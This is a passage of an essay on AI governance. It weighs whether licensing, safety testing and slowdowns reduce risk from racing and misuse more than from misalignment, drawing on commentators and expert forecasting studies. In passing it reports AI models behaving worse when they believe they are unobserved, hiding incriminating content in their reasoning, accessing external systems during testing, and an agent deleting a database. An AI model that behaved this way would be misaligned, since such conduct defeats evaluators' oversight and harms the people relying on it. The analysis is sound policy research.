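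Defenses against misuse can also work well together even if none is especially good, because an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose customer checks stop half of attackers, safeguards stop 80% of the rest, and DNA screening stops half of those who remain. Only 5% get through. A regulator trying to catch a misaligned model, by contrast, has to succeed at every step: detecting the problem, acting on it and fixing it.

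That figure assumes that the barriers work independently, but a skilled attacker who gets past one will probably find the next easier. Even with a 5% success rate, 20 serious attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Amodei admits that few people may want to carry out such an attack, but points out that it only has to happen once.

### Where Amodei and Hendrycks stand on alignment

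Both men emphasize racing and misuse, but neither thinks alignment is easy.

Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He thinks this idea wrongly assumes that a model must single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find a wide range of humanlike personalities in models. But he considers misalignment a real risk, expects many hidden problems in training, and doesn't trust tests to find them. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

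He is optimistic that better training, research into models' inner workings, public disclosure and laws can together handle the danger. He worries most about whether the laws will be passed and how the least responsible companies will behave. So a good part of the misalignment risk he describes comes from companies skipping precautions, and the proposed explanation predicts that people who focus on this kind of risk will expect more from rules.

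His opinion of rules has changed, however, without any clear change in his opinion of alignment. In January 2026 he wanted to start with transparency laws. Later in the year, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to airplanes and called for much more:

- mandatory outside tests for four dangers, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three
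- a government power to block a model that fails
- strong security for model weights
- prompt reports of safety incidents

He attributes the change to evidence of danger, above all the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. In 2023 and 2024, he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules. So two people who agree about alignment could disagree about a law because one of them thinks regulators don't yet know what to test for.

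Amodei also has a commercial interest, since a law that bound its rivals would remove Anthropic's cost disadvantage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains instead that Amodei affirms his commitment to racing and rules out doing much about it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is harder to place. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They describe managing AI risk as "not primarily a technical challenge", which sounds like the opposite of MIRI's position. But they are very pessimistic about what they call an intelligence recursion, where AIs design the next generation of AIs without human help. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year. If people start a recursion and run it as fast as possible, with the best existing safeguards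 in place, they think that losing control is "highly likely and the default".

By the definitions used here, that catastrophe counts as an unsolved-alignment catastrophe, because the only known way to prevent it is not to start. But Hendrycks and colleagues blame racing for the decision to start, because they fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If a survey asked Hendrycks for the main cause of AI risk, he might answer "racing", although his account of the technical problem is closer to MIRI's.

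He divides his policies the same way. He wants safeguards, security rules and chip licenses to guard against terrorists, and a legislature could require most of these now. To restrain a race between superpowers, he relies on the threat of sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. He considers a voluntary moratorium unrealistic because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. Hendrycks's views therefore fit the proposed explanation for misuse, but they also show that someone can blame a race without expecting much from licensing.

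### Rivals that the law doesn't reach

Amodei believes that if every democratic country stopped AI development, authoritarian countries would continue. A national rule is even weaker, because it covers only the companies that one country can regulate.

Such a rule can still help. Return to the race between two teams in which e and μ are both 1, and suppose a law makes only the home team take full precautions. The foreign team no longer has to keep up with a reckless opponent, so its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82, up from 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. But the foreign team now wins two races out of three, and legislators may care more about that than about the lower risk of disaster. The result depends on the foreign team knowing about the law, believing that it will last, and fearing a disaster as much as the home team does.

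Amodei's answer is to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He thinks this could give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully. The race model partly supports this, because a leader with a bigger lead chooses more safety. But American companies could waste the lead by racing one another, so he also wants a common legal framework at home. His case for domestic rules therefore depends partly on export controls, and someone who expects smuggling or Chinese chipmaking to defeat those controls should expect less from the rules.

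*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that the world would need regulation even if researchers solved alignment, because one company's success at alignment doesn't stop another from building a dangerous system. The regulation it describes, worldwide limits on who can use advanced AI, goes far beyond ordinary rules. A commenter replied that an aligned AI could expand its research, industry and defenses so far that later misaligned systems would have no chance against it. On that view, a lasting ban is necessary only if technical alignment fails, so the value of controlling other developers may depend on what alignment can achieve.

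### Models that anyone can download

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and no agency can recall it. A licensing law could forbid American companies from publishing dangerous weights, but Sophie points out in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that Chinese companies still publish theirs, while even Meta has kept its most capable model closed.

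Dangerous abilities become downloadable soon after they appear in closed models. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability.

*How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on those with public questions but by 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers may have trained their open models on material close to the public questions. If so, the private tests give a better idea of what an attacker could do with one.

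A safeguard on a closed model therefore mostly delays a patient attacker. The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in that time. Four months is long enough to fix a web browser that updates itself, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that power grids and water systems can go years or decades without a repair. Vaccines and air filters would also take much longer than four months to reach most people. Even browsers aren't entirely safe. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

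DNA screening doesn't have this weakness, because the supplier can refuse an order whichever model the customer used. In the example of the three barriers, an attacker with a downloaded model avoids the customer checks and the safeguards, so the share who get through rises from 5% to 50%, and only screening stops the rest. Someone who fears misuse could reasonably expect little from licensing AI developers and a great deal from regulating DNA suppliers.

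An article on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, similarly calls mandatory domestic safety testing a good start, but argues that keeping powerful AI from spreading will also take international measures.

These limits can remove most of the difference between what the invented biosecurity specialist and the alignment pessimist expect from the licensing bill. The specialist expected it to remove 30% of the risk from skipped precautions and 40% of the risk from misuse, and so 29% of the total. Suppose she decides that foreign rivals reduce the 30% to 10%, and that downloadable models reduce the 40% to 20%. She still blames racing and misuse for 80% of the danger, but she now expects the bill to remove 13% of the total. The pessimist, using the same revised figures, expects 7%. Although neither has changed their mind about alignment, the gap between their estimates has shrunk from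 18 percentage points to 6.

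## What do people who think alignment is fairly easy expect?

Matthew Barnett, who often writes against the usual arguments for AI risk, thinks alignment will probably be fairly easy. (He is not the Barnett who works with Scher at MIRI.) In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he listed some unusual beliefs about AI that made him more optimistic than most of his readers and "less likely to support heavy regulations on AI".

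The simple version of the proposed explanation doesn't predict this, because it implies that someone who sees no unsolved technical problem should expect more from ordinary rules than MIRI does. But in the difficulty model, the optimist gained nothing from six extra months, because developers would have solved alignment in time without them.

The people who expect the most from ordinary rules may be those who think alignment is moderately hard. *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the risk of an AI takeover at something like 1% to 40% and thinks many technical and governance measures would each help a bit. If he is typical of this group, people expect more from ordinary rules as alignment looks harder to them, then less as their views approach MIRI's.

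### Why developers might fix the problem anyway

In *AI is easy to control*, AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. If they are right, no policy could reduce that risk by more than about one percentage point.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) explains the optimism by comparing AI training with bringing up children. Parents can't see or edit what happens in a child's brain, so they rely on example, reward and punishment, and most children still turn out reasonably well. Engineers can read and change every number in a neural network. Their usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly works out which small changes to these numbers would most improve the model's performance and makes them.

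If a model were secretly planning to kill its users, that plan would be part of the computation that gradient descent adjusts. Plotting murder doesn't help a model earn good ratings, and gradient descent tends to favor the simplest solution that performs well, so Belrose thinks training would almost surely weaken the plan. Evolution offers a rough precedent. The brain's reward system is simple enough for genes to encode, yet it reliably gives people empathy and parental instincts. (It also gives them a desire for revenge.)

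Belrose doesn't count a model as misaligned just because a user can trick it, since con men can also fool honest human assistants. Scher and colleagues treat such tricks as evidence that developers can't yet align their models. By Belrose's narrower definition, it was hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned.

The weakness in this argument is that training can only penalize bad behavior that affects the score. A commenter on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* imagined AIs that behave well until they are doing work too hard for people to check. GPT-6 Astra's ability to hide incriminating information in its written reasoning is also some evidence against Belrose's 2023 argument, although the ability to hide a plan doesn't show that the model has one.

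Barnett answers in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that checking work is usually easier than doing it, so people should be able to tell whether an AI slightly smarter than they are is behaving badly, and reward it accordingly. They could then use that AI to help align a smarter one, and so on. Someone else, replying to the commenter who imagined the deceptive AIs, thought there was reasonable hope for this kind of method but that the chance of failure shouldn't be put below 1% without a concrete plan. If there were ten generations of AI and each step had an independent 99% chance of success, the chain would fail about 10% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, each step would need to succeed 99.9% of the time.

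Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely less on alignment itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system has to perform well at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot tries to steal paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible, they expect people to shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run anything important. They consider deception an engineering problem, which developers can address by improving tests and examining the model's internals.

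They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. The risk of nuclear war, by contrast, depends mostly on events that nobody can predict.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that people can control AI without aligning it, and that they can give speculative risks low priority. The asteroid example doesn't support giving them low priority, since a 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep watching and, had the measurements taken longer, to prepare. Gradual adoption also offers little protection inside an AI company. The unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during testing, before any customer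 had started using it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think training models to refuse harmful requests is "extremely brittle" and probably always will be, so a survey question about alignment difficulty could easily misclassify them as pessimists. They don't think this brittleness leads to catastrophe, because they expect most of the protection to come from outside the model.

### Could a pause increase the risk?

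Belrose expects a realistic pause to make catastrophe more likely, which would give it negative leverage. Alignment researchers learn by trying their methods on capable models, and a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4 or weaker. Belrose points out that before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and thinks their theories from that period did little good and may have misled the field. Belrose therefore thinks a year without better models is worth much less than it is in the difficulty model.

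If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty. Developers could then train far stronger models as soon as the pause ended. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability like this, because they leave engineers no time to correct mistakes. During the pause, the least careful researchers might also move to countries that hadn't paused.

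A pause now would leave researchers with much better models to study than GPT-4. The argument about chips also applies best to proposals that restrict only software, and the treaty proposed by MIRI's technical team would also cover chips. Belrose separately objects that a government powerful enough to enforce such global plans could become a permanent tyranny.

Most of this barely applies to licensing or reporting rules that let development continue, but two of Belrose's warnings do. Companies might exploit loopholes in the legal definition of a frontier model, and safety research that needs government approval might slow down, as medical research does under the US Food and Drug Administration.

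People can also oppose a pause because they value its consequences differently. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI now with pausing electricity in 1880. The post predicts that people and AIs will live together peacefully, but it also argues that AIs' lives matter morally and that human extinction would not be the end of everything valuable. Someone who holds these moral views might oppose a pause even if they thought it would save humanity.

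### Would governments act without being pushed?

Barnett is less worried that governments will ignore AI. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, he argued that many stories about AI catastrophe wrongly assume that humanity won't pay attention. He expected AI to improve visibly over years and regulators to become stricter as it did.

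Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Testers might put a model in a simulation, have a second model check whether it was lying, or alter its weights to make it "drunk" and then question it. He didn't claim that these methods would always work, but he expected that if deception proved very hard to catch, the evidence would build up and regulators would adapt.

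His bigger worry was that legislators would act hastily. He cited the US copyright law of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying was legal. Some people argue that the law discouraged research on cryptography and so made computers less secure.

So Barnett can think a rule would work and still see little value in campaigning for it. Suppose deception tests would remove 20% of the risk from misalignment, and there is a 75% chance that the government will require them in time anyway. A campaign that makes the requirement certain then removes only another 5% of the risk. For someone who agrees about the tests but thinks the chance is 10% without a campaign, the same campaign removes 18%.

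The record since 2023 is mixed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Congress has yet to pass any of the frontier AI bills described earlier, but California and New York have passed reporting laws. Several commenters had told Barnett that safety campaigners deserved much of the credit for the progress he described, and one warned that progress might stall or reverse without them.

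In the comments on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, a reader asked Barnett for an example of the proposals he considered insufficiently nuanced. Barnett named some AI pause proposals, especially those with no way to adjust the rules in response to new evidence. He acknowledged that his disagreement with them "often comes down to a more fundamental disagreement about the difficulty of alignment".

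Another commenter guessed that alignment difficulty also explained most of their disagreement about how competently humanity would respond. The commenter found the recent regulation only slightly encouraging, because it made an eventual halt to AI development a little more likely. They wrote that until people understand AI systems about as well as engineers understand other dangerous technology, "little short of a Stop is going to reduce my alarm much".

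Here two people, one on each side, say they disagree about policy because they disagree about how hard alignment is. But they are only two people, and Barnett was discussing pauses, not licensing. Others in the thread doubted regulation for different reasons. One expected AI companies to capture their regulators, as oil companies had, and another thought AI might suddenly start improving itself too fast for any regulator to keep up.

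The second commenter guesses that pessimists distrust governments partly because they think the task is almost impossible. If so, distrust of government is not an entirely separate explanation for their doubts about regulation. A study that compared only people with equal trust in government would then hide part of the effect of their beliefs about alignment.

### Rules about using AI and rules about building it

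Narayanan and Kapoor expect some ordinary rules to help a good deal. They point out that companies cut corners on safety in steamboats, meatpacking, mining and aviation, and argue that such races to the bottom end when regulation makes companies bear the cost of their own carelessness. Their modern example is self-driving cars, where Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, had worse safety results, and fell behind largely because it lost its license.

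They want regulators in each industry to set rules for how companies use AI. They oppose requiring licenses to build or distribute powerful models, a policy they group with others under "nonproliferation". They argue that criminals can ignore a licensing law and that licensing leaves fewer companies in the market. If many products then rely on the same model, one flaw can affect them all. They prefer policies that build resilience, by which they mean society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them.

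Kapoor and Narayanan brought this argument up to date in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They demand a stronger justification for a rule if it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Across the two essays, their opinions of particular measures are roughly these:

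| Measure | Their opinion |
|---|---|
| Licenses to build or release models | Opposed |
| Voluntary evaluations before release | Fairly mild, and could give defenders time to prepare |
| Export controls on chips | Modest, but weak at stopping dangerous abilities from spreading |
| Transparency and incident reporting | In favor, whatever AI turns out to be like |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | In favor, whether or not the attacker uses AI |

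Asking whether they support "AI regulation" would therefore reveal very little. They also admit that resilience needs funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government isn't very good at. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where they agree with people who fear AI much more. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan writes that there is work to do on catastrophic risk "but we're on track", which fits poorly with these problems.

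*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". But it says the policy conclusions of people who hold this view may be right, because the West must not slow its defenses while its adversaries improve their attacks. So people can agree about policy while disagreeing about how hard AI is to control.

### What is left if alignment is easy

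One reader who commented on Pope's essay *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* granted for the sake of argument that alignment might be much easier than Yudkowsky thinks, but noted that Pope seemed to assume developers would try to align their systems. A company afraid of a rival might skip even easy alignment work, and a terrorist might train a model to do harm. Easy alignment removes the risk that developers won't know how to align AI, but these two dangers remain.

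Suppose an optimist puts the total risk of catastrophe at 5%, made up of 4 percentage points from misuse, 0.8 from skipped precautions and 0.2 from unsolved alignment. If the invented licensing bill works as well against each source of risk as first assumed, it would remove 1.85 points, or 37% of the total. The biosecurity specialist expected it to remove 5.8 points, or 29% of a higher total. The optimist expects the bill to remove fewer points but a larger share of the risk, so whether governance has less leverage for people who think alignment is easy can depend on which measure is used.

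The optimist may also think, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that licensing does little against misuse. If its efficacy against misuse is 5% instead of 40%, the bill removes only 9% of the total, close to the 11% the alignment pessimist expected. The two would then give nearly the same answer in a survey for almost opposite reasons.

Easy alignment could also make concentration of power worse, because an AI that reliably does what its owner wants will also obey a dictator. Pope argues that AI will be much easier to control than people, and that this favors governments and large companies. Narrower rules might help, such as a ban on governments using AI for mass censorship.

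Pope thinks a pause that covered every leading company would probably reduce concentration by letting others catch up, while one that covered only half of them would probably increase it. He also warns that if a licensing agency could reject any use of AI it considered inappropriate, politicians would fight to control the agency. He thinks the agency should consider only specific safety concerns, and should define them narrowly and measure them as objectively as possible.

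## Do experts expect policy to reduce misuse and racing more than misalignment?

Most of the people described so far disagree about what policy can do against each danger, but few give numbers. The proposed explanation holds only if experts in general expect policy to remove a much larger share of the risk from racing and misuse than of the risk from misaligned AI.

The most direct evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries gave their views on 24 risks. In a Delphi study, researchers put the same questions to a panel several times and share the group's answers and reasons between rounds, so that people can change their minds. This study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three.

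For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios:

- *Business as usual*: organizations and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks.
- *Pragmatic mitigations*: organizations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to deal with those risks.

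MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. It told experts to go by whichever kind of harm was worst. A financial disaster that killed nobody therefore counted, though it would be far less severe than the extinction that Soares expects.

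### How far each risk fell

These are the panel's average probabilities of catastrophe for six of the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse) | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
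| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |

I calculated the last column from rounded figures, so it could be off by a few points. For misalignment, Saeri and colleagues report an 8-point fall to 9%, which implies a starting figure of about 17%.

The estimated risk from racing fell the most, as the explanation predicts. The estimate for misuse didn't fit the explanation, because it fell by one percentage point more than the estimate for misalignment but by a slightly smaller share of its starting value.

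Suppose we put the panel's figures for misalignment, racing and misuse into the route-share formula in place of the invented licensing bill's 5%, 30% and 40%. The alignment pessimist, who attributes 80% of the risk to unsolved alignment, would then expect mitigations to remove 48% of the total risk, compared with 11% under the bill. The biosecurity specialist would expect 50%, compared with 29%.

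The experts expected mitigations to reduce the severity of all 24 risks by fairly similar amounts. The average severity rating for each risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale of harm. The experts may have been reacting to the general idea of "mitigations" as much as thinking through what could be done about each risk.

### Why racing might have fallen furthest

Racing is dangerous mainly because companies and governments skip precautions. Experts considering the second scenario had to imagine companies and governments trying to take those precautions, which comes close to assuming that the danger from racing is gone. This assumption reduces the danger much less when it comes from a terrorist, who isn't part of those organizations, or from a technical problem that nobody knows how to solve.

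One panelist did see reason for optimism about racing itself, because they thought there were "very easy things industry can do" to cool a race. For example, developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another, set minimum standards and share safety research. The panelist was less certain about races between countries.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's own website, suggests that competition between companies or countries helps explain why some risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations. It also points out that if one country regulates dangerous AI and others don't, the whole world might still be at risk. This is hard to reconcile with racing's fall to 7%, unless many experts included some kind of international agreement among the mitigations.

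The experts may well have pictured different policies. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short because they thought details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor people on numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. As a result, one expert could have pictured a reporting law and another a treaty with China. An expert who rated misalignment wrote that much of the reduction would come from "slowing down AI progress", along with rules forcing companies to adopt basic security. By the definitions used here, that answer includes both a time-buying measure and ordinary rules.

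Differences could also arise because a high risk has more room to fall than a low one. Comparing percentage reductions instead of percentage-point reductions removes most of this effect. Environmental harm started at 17%, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, almost the same as racing, yet it fell only half as far. This suggests that the starting level doesn't explain all of the differences. However, Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate the effect of the starting level from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun.

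The experts also rated only risks in their own fields. Of these experts, 68 had expertise in racing, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in misalignment. If people who study races tend to work on policy and to have more faith in it, the larger fall for racing could be due to who answered.

The difference isn't very large either. Had racing fallen by the same share as misuse, it would have ended at about 9.5% instead of 7%. The 95% confidence interval for racing's starting figure runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so a gap of 2.5 points is small by comparison. (The falls are probably more reliable than the starting figures, because the same people answered for both scenarios.)

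### Is the misuse figure too low?

One panelist wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than the catastrophic threshold, which the panelist took to be $20 billion a year. Someone who believes that should put nearly all their points on catastrophe in both scenarios. Even a policy they expected to prevent most deaths could then make little difference to their answer.

A few such answers would noticeably shrink the expected reduction. If 4 of the 84 misuse experts had put the probability of catastrophe at 100% in both scenarios, the other 80 would, on average, have expected it to fall from about 17% to 7.6%. That is a 55% reduction, close to the figure for racing.

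The misuse category is also broad, covering both a lone attacker who gets help from a commercial chatbot and a government that builds autonomous weapons. A licensing agency could make the chatbot's developer add safeguards, but it would have little control over an army. An expert who thought mainly about armies might reasonably expect little from policy, even if they shared all of the invented biosecurity specialist's fears.

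The "dangerous capabilities" category doesn't help separate the routes, because it covers harm through misuse, misalignment and accidents. It also overlaps with other categories, since an AI that helped someone make a pathogen could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Because of this overlap, adding up the panel's probabilities wouldn't show how much of the risk comes from each route, and the 18 risks rated at 10% or more don't imply that catastrophe is almost certain.

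### Two kinds of misalignment in one category

The study's misalignment category covers any AI that acts against human goals or values, especially those of its designers or users. It combines misalignment caused by skipped precautions with misalignment caused by unsolved alignment problems, although if the proposed explanation is right, policy should do far more to reduce the first kind.

Suppose mitigations remove 58% of the misalignment risk that comes from skipped precautions, the same as for racing, but only 5% of the risk from unsolved alignment. This would produce the 47% average fall only if unsolved alignment made up about a fifth of all misalignment risk. If it made up half, mitigations would have to remove about 36% of the risk from unsolved alignment, much more than the invented licensing bill did.

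So the result fits two different opinions. The experts might agree with MIRI that policy can do little about an unsolved problem, but think most misalignment over five years will come from carelessness. Or they might think policy can also do a lot about the unsolved problem, perhaps by funding research.

The five-year limit makes the first opinion more plausible. An expert who expects superintelligence in 2040 would leave it out of an estimate that stops at 2030, and would instead consider weaker systems that engineers have a better chance of fixing. One panelist expected a growing number of narrow AIs, each pursuing a goal such as profit or user engagement, to cause many smaller misalignments. Another described a coding agent deleting part of a company's database, and imagined the same happening to an aviation agency's records. These faults are serious, but they aren't why Barnett and Scher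 call for a halt.

Some comments did sound more like MIRI. One expert objected that "we have no unified theory" for understanding or preventing the emergence of unwanted goals, and another thought mitigations would reduce the risk only a little. A third was more hopeful about methods for detecting AIs that secretly work against their developers. (A fourth doubted that models have goals of their own at all.)

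Averages can hide this kind of disagreement. For example, nine out of ten experts might think mitigations would reduce the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from 10% to 3%, while the tenth, a pessimist, expects a fall from 80% to 63%. The group's average would fall from 17% to 9%, as in the study, even though the nine expect a 70% cut and the pessimist expects 21%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts did disagree sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and that misalignment was among the risks with more disagreement. So we can't tell from the average fall whether individual pessimists expect policy to reduce the risk by a smaller proportion.

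The researchers mainly wanted to know which risks are worst, who is vulnerable and who is responsible, and they say they didn't ask which mitigations would work. The study is still the only one here in which a panel assessed racing, misuse and misalignment under the same two scenarios, but its evidence for the explanation is weak.

### What specific safeguards do to biological risk

People who expect a lot from rules against misuse usually have particular measures in mind, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a study in which 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters answered questions about such measures. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.

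The experts estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. By the experts' own reasoning, the 0.3% estimate was therefore out of date soon after they gave it.

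The question about safeguards used a different capability. Suppose AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. These are the median expert's estimates:

| Situation in 2028 | Chance of such an epidemic that year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a refusal). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders. Together, these measures cut the total risk by 68%. They removed 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added, or about 89%.

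That 89% may be a little too high, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If it lowered the original 0.3% to 0.2%, for example, 0.2 points of the remaining risk would still come from AI, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of what AI added. The estimates are also medians, so the expert in the middle of the group on one question may not be in the middle on the next.

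Even so, these experts expected much more from safeguards than the Delphi panel did. One likely reason is that they knew what the safeguards were and assumed that companies and governments had put them in place. They were also considering a single danger. An annual risk of 1.5% adds up to about 7% over five years, far below the Delphi panel's 21% for misuse, even though the death threshold for the epidemic was only a tenth as high. The Delphi figure must therefore include many harms besides biological attacks, or the panelists must have been much more worried than these experts.

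The forecast is hard to apply to a licensing law today because it assumes that frontier models stay private, whereas the best downloadable models now trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Most of the benefit might also come from screening DNA orders, which isn't a rule about AI developers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's results support the claim that experts expect some rules against misuse to help a great deal. But the institute didn't ask the same people how much comparable measures would help against misalignment, so its results can't show that experts expect less from rules against misaligned AI.

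### Earlier evidence

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to asking about ordinary rules. They gave 76 experts a list of 27 measures and asked whether each would effectively reduce four risks named in the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. These are some of the measures that did best, with the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks:

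| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Risk limits that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

Most of these experts thought reporting and evaluation rules would help, but the level of agreement doesn't measure how much risk they expected the rules to remove. If everyone expected incident reports to remove 2% of a risk, all of them could truthfully agree that reports would be effective. A measure that half the group expected to remove 60% of the risk, and the other half expected to do nothing, would get only 50% agreement. The table therefore doesn't show that reporting does more good than a halt.

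Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. These assumptions nearly guarantee that someone acts on a bad result, which is the step many skeptics doubt in the three-step chain for an evaluation rule.

The survey's respondents, who included specialists in AI safety, judged what audits and reports would do about four risks (blackouts, elections, weapons and discrimination), but not about misalignment. The survey found broad support for ordinary rules in 2024, but it doesn't show whether experts expect policy to reduce these risks more than misalignment.

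In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. The institute, a nonprofit, had just called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. About 20 technical experts, policy experts and experienced forecasters took part, and an average of five or six of them answered each question.

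The evidence is indirect, as their forecast about hardware policy shows. The median forecast was a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 with policies on hardware, and a 68% chance without them. A developer counted as at the forefront if its largest training run used at least about a tenth of the computing power used to train the first transformative AI. Fewer competitors should make a race safer, according to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but the forecast doesn't cover how much safer, or whether the remaining developers could align what they built.

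With so few forecasters, one person changing their answer can move the median a lot. If five forecasters answer 40%, 45%, 51%, 70% and 80%, the median is 51%. If the one who answered 51% switches to 75%, the median rises to 70%. Metaculus described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience".

The workshop also produced stories about how policies might come about. In one, terrorists use AI in 2026 to hack politicians and blackmail them, partly with faked recordings. The scandal leads governments to negotiate a treaty banning training runs above 10²⁸ FLOP. This is only a story, and its limit is 10,000 times as high as the one Scher and colleagues propose, but it is relevant to adding up routes because a disaster caused by misuse could create the political will for a measure that also reduces the danger from misalignment.

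### Why slow progress isn't a slowdown policy

A more recent set of forecasts looks at first like an estimate of what a slowdown would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions the same pool of experts repeatedly about the future of AI. It defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI would directly cause one:

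| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts put the risk this century at 10% if AI develops quickly and 2% if it develops slowly. They were comparing two ways the technology might turn out, and nobody told them that a government had caused the difference, so their estimates don't show that slowing AI down would lower the risk by that much.

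If AI progress is slow without any policy slowing it, powerful AI is probably harder to build than people thought, which would also lower the risk for the rest of the century. But if progress is slow because a government is holding back companies that could otherwise build powerful AI, the danger returns when the policy ends or someone evades it.

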